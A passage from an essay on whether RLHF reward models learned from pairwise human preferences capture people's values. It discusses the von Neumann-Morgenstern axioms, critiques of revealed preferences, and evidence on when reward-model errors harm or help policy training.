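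One-word answers to grand questions are probably rare in preference data, so these prompts test the reward where the labels provide the least information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, calls the reward "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", and this result is an example. The result doesn't show that the two reward models would disagree about ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

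A reward model can benefit from what it inherits from pretraining. One that recognises a dangerous dose probably learned about doses from its pretraining text, because few labelers compare enough medication answers to teach it. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than ones built on a Llama model ten times the size. But someone who claims that a reward model's preference for freedom over love came from the labelers needs to show that the preference persists when the base model changes. Even then, the preference could come from pretraining, because different base models learn from much of the same text.

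### Asking people about the trained policy

The most direct test is to have people judge the policy's own answers. This checks the reward on the outputs it has encouraged, so it can catch over-optimisation that held-out accuracy misses. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because engineers care about the policy and even the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Companies such as Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, run such tests by showing users two answers side by side.

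In *IntelliAsk* (2026), for example, people compared questions from a model trained to ask good research questions with questions from GPT-4.1 and two other models. The first model's questions won between 81% and 96% of the pairs.

A result like that is good evidence that training helped. It is weaker evidence about the reward, because a policy can improve a lot under a reward that is wrong in many places. The new judgements are also pairwise choices, so they have the same limitations as the old ones. If labelers overrate confident answers, new judges probably will too. Counting wins also ignores how serious each error is. In the earlier example of one medication question and three thank-you notes, model B gives a dangerously wrong answer to the medication question but would still win three of the four comparisons.

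Together, these tests can establish the first claim fairly well and parts of the second. Establishing the third requires information about the size of preferences, such as the amounts Whitfill and Slocum collected. Before testing the fourth, we would need to know whether any set of choices could be good evidence of what people value, and whether values fit on a single scale at all.

### The argument from rational choice

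The best-known argument for a single scale comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published a theorem about it in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state its four axioms for any lotteries A, B and C:

1. Completeness: the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
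2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

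If the axioms are reasonable, anyone with reasonable preferences already has a scalar reward, so it is more than an engineering convenience. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that a scalar reward is also practical, because the designer only has to say how good each outcome is and can let the agent work out how likely each one is in a complicated environment.

However, labelers choose between two finished answers, while the theorem gets its information about the size of reward differences from choices involving gambles. To place the vague medication answer between the correct and the dangerous one, we would ask at what odds a person would swap it for a gamble between the other two. If the correct, vague and dangerous answers have rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the person should accept the gamble only when it gives at least a 90% chance of the correct answer. If the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, a 10%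 chance is enough.

Lotteries could even settle the exchange rate between prompts. Bowling and colleagues show how to express "A beats B by α times as much as C beats D" as a judgement that two lotteries are equally good:

( A with probability 1/(1 + α), D with probability α/(1 + α) ) ∼ ( B with probability 1/(1 + α), C with probability α/(1 + α) )

Suppose the gap in value between the correct and dangerous medication answers is ten times the gap between the polished and plain thank-you notes. A person should then be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives a 1/11 chance of the correct medication answer and a 10/11 chance of the plain note. The second gives a 1/11 chance of the dangerous answer and a 10/11 chance of the polished note. Comparisons of finished answers don't include choices between lotteries, so the fitted gaps could miss the tenfold difference even if the person satisfies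 all four axioms.

An engineer could ask labelers about lotteries, but the answers might be unreliable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites decades of research showing that people misjudge high and low probabilities and react to how a choice is framed.

Lambert goes further and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. Only some of these violate the axioms. Intransitive preferences break the second axiom, but a person who cares about both accuracy and tone can satisfy every axiom by trading one off against the other consistently, and preferences that change next year can be consistent today.

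Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly dispute completeness, the assumption that a person always either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they would risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, without finding them equally good. Improving one option slightly can help distinguish these cases. If the countries were equally good, a small improvement should tip the balance, but another $100 a year would probably still leave this person unable to rank them. A labeler who marks two answers "about the same" may find them equally good or be unable to rank them.

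Completeness doesn't seem to be a requirement of rationality, though it may be a fair approximation for most requests to a chatbot. Its defenders argue that people who lack a preference can be exploited. Such a person might swap A for B, which they can't compare, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem right that the person can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down.

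Bowling and colleagues prove that when an agent earns rewards step by step, a fifth axiom is needed in addition to the four for the reward to depend only on what has just happened. The preference for keeping a promise, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention, is hard to express in such a reward because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the agent said earlier. A reward model that scores a whole answer together with its prompt avoids this problem within that conversation.

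### Whether preferences are evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. On their account, a person judges the options by separate values, such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs these against each other where possible, and then decides. A comparison records only the decision. Often the person had not made that decision before being asked, so they construct the preference on the spot, partly from the context. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws a similar distinction, defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, while preferences depend on how they currently understand the options.

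The best argument for this view is that people can give the same label for reasons that lead to different preferences in new situations. Suppose two labelers both prefer the correct medication answer, one because it is safe and the other because it gives an exact dose. If a later question is too uncertain for an exact dose, the first would want the model to refer the user to a pharmacist, while the second would still want a number. Without the reasons, their identical labels don't determine which way a reward model should generalise. *R-Align* gives some support for this, because it found that the quality of a reward model's reasons predicted much more than its verdicts did.

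The labelers' role also affects what their judgements can establish. They usually judge how well an answer follows an instruction, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish from how good it is for the person overall. If someone asks for help working through a fourth night without sleep, a well-written answer may deserve to win the comparison but may not be what the person needs.

Gabriel makes the wider point that "alignment" could have at least six targets:

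| Target | The AI does what | One of Gabriel's worries |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The person tells it to do | It may take them too literally |
| Expressed intentions | The person means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | The person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | The person would want if rational and informed | Informed people can still want to harm others |
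| Interests | Is objectively best for the person | Different people's interests conflict |
| Values | It morally ought to do, as an individual or society sees it | Somebody has to decide whose values count |

He has three more objections to revealed preferences. Some preferences concern how other people should live, and satisfying those could restrict other people's freedom. Others have adapted to hardship, so someone who has had little may ask for little. Choices also provide the least evidence about emergencies and other rare situations, where the right decision may matter most. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough for robust alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of current methods and adds that these methods treat preferences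 as uniform and unchanging.

Defenders of comparisons can reply that labelers, unlike ordinary consumers, judge answers for other people and follow written instructions. A developer who worries about self-harm or prejudice can write instructions that rule these out. This answers some of Gabriel's objections, but the values then come largely from the instructions, so the reward expresses the developer's standard as labelers apply it.

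A second reply is that a reward model starts from a language model, so it doesn't learn from comparisons alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. If so, many varied comparisons could be enough to show which of these concepts labelers are using. The experiments with Gemma and Llama are a reason not to rely on this too heavily, since the two base models filled the gaps in the data differently.

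Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for limited tasks such as planning a trip or checking homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort or correctness against length. For general assistants, they want the people affected to negotiate standards suited to the assistant's role. Somebody would still have to judge whether particular answers meet those standards, and asking which of two answers meets them better is a sensible way to do it. Their argument is therefore mostly about which question labelers should answer and who should set it, and less about whether to keep collecting comparisons.

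### The reward as a useful proxy

Many engineers would say that the fourth claim is too demanding a standard. They would argue that a reward model only has to improve the policy, and that people can correct the model when it stops doing so. Lambert calls a learned reward "a moving, noisy proxy", and no identification theorem shows that a proxy must be accurate to be useful.

Shang and colleagues give the best argument for this position by proving that some errors do no harm and some even help. In their simplest setting, training changes the logit of an answer, the number that the policy converts into a probability, at the rate

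π(y) · ( r(y) − V )

where V is the policy's current average reward. Mistakes about answers that score below V therefore usually don't matter, since the policy is moving away from them anyway. Mistakes about very unlikely answers matter little, at least over a limited amount of training.

An error in the reward model can help the policy learn the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.37, about 26 times as fast, so the policy moves quickly towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit grows.

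Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once. The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when it got half credit for each, but learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both kinds of reward tended to teach both.

The same error can be harmful in another use. With the rewards above, a sample of 16 answers contains the best one only 15% of the time. In most of the other cases, best-of-16 should return the mediocre answer, but the flawed reward rates it no higher than the bad ones. Whether an error is harmless therefore depends on the policy and the algorithm as well as the reward model. Engineers can't yet reliably predict which errors will be harmless. Shang and colleagues designed an accuracy measure that ignores errors likely to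 be harmless. It usually predicted policy improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4.

The argument therefore depends on renewed feedback, which has its own limits. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away. People can correct only the faults they notice, and comparing more answers to the same prompt still won't show which prompts matter more. Feedback also comes after the policy has answered, which is acceptable when the answer is a plain thank-you note but not when it recommends a dangerous dose.

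The proxy view is still the easiest of the three to defend, because it is the weakest claim. It justifies using a reward model with a particular policy while people keep checking the results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.
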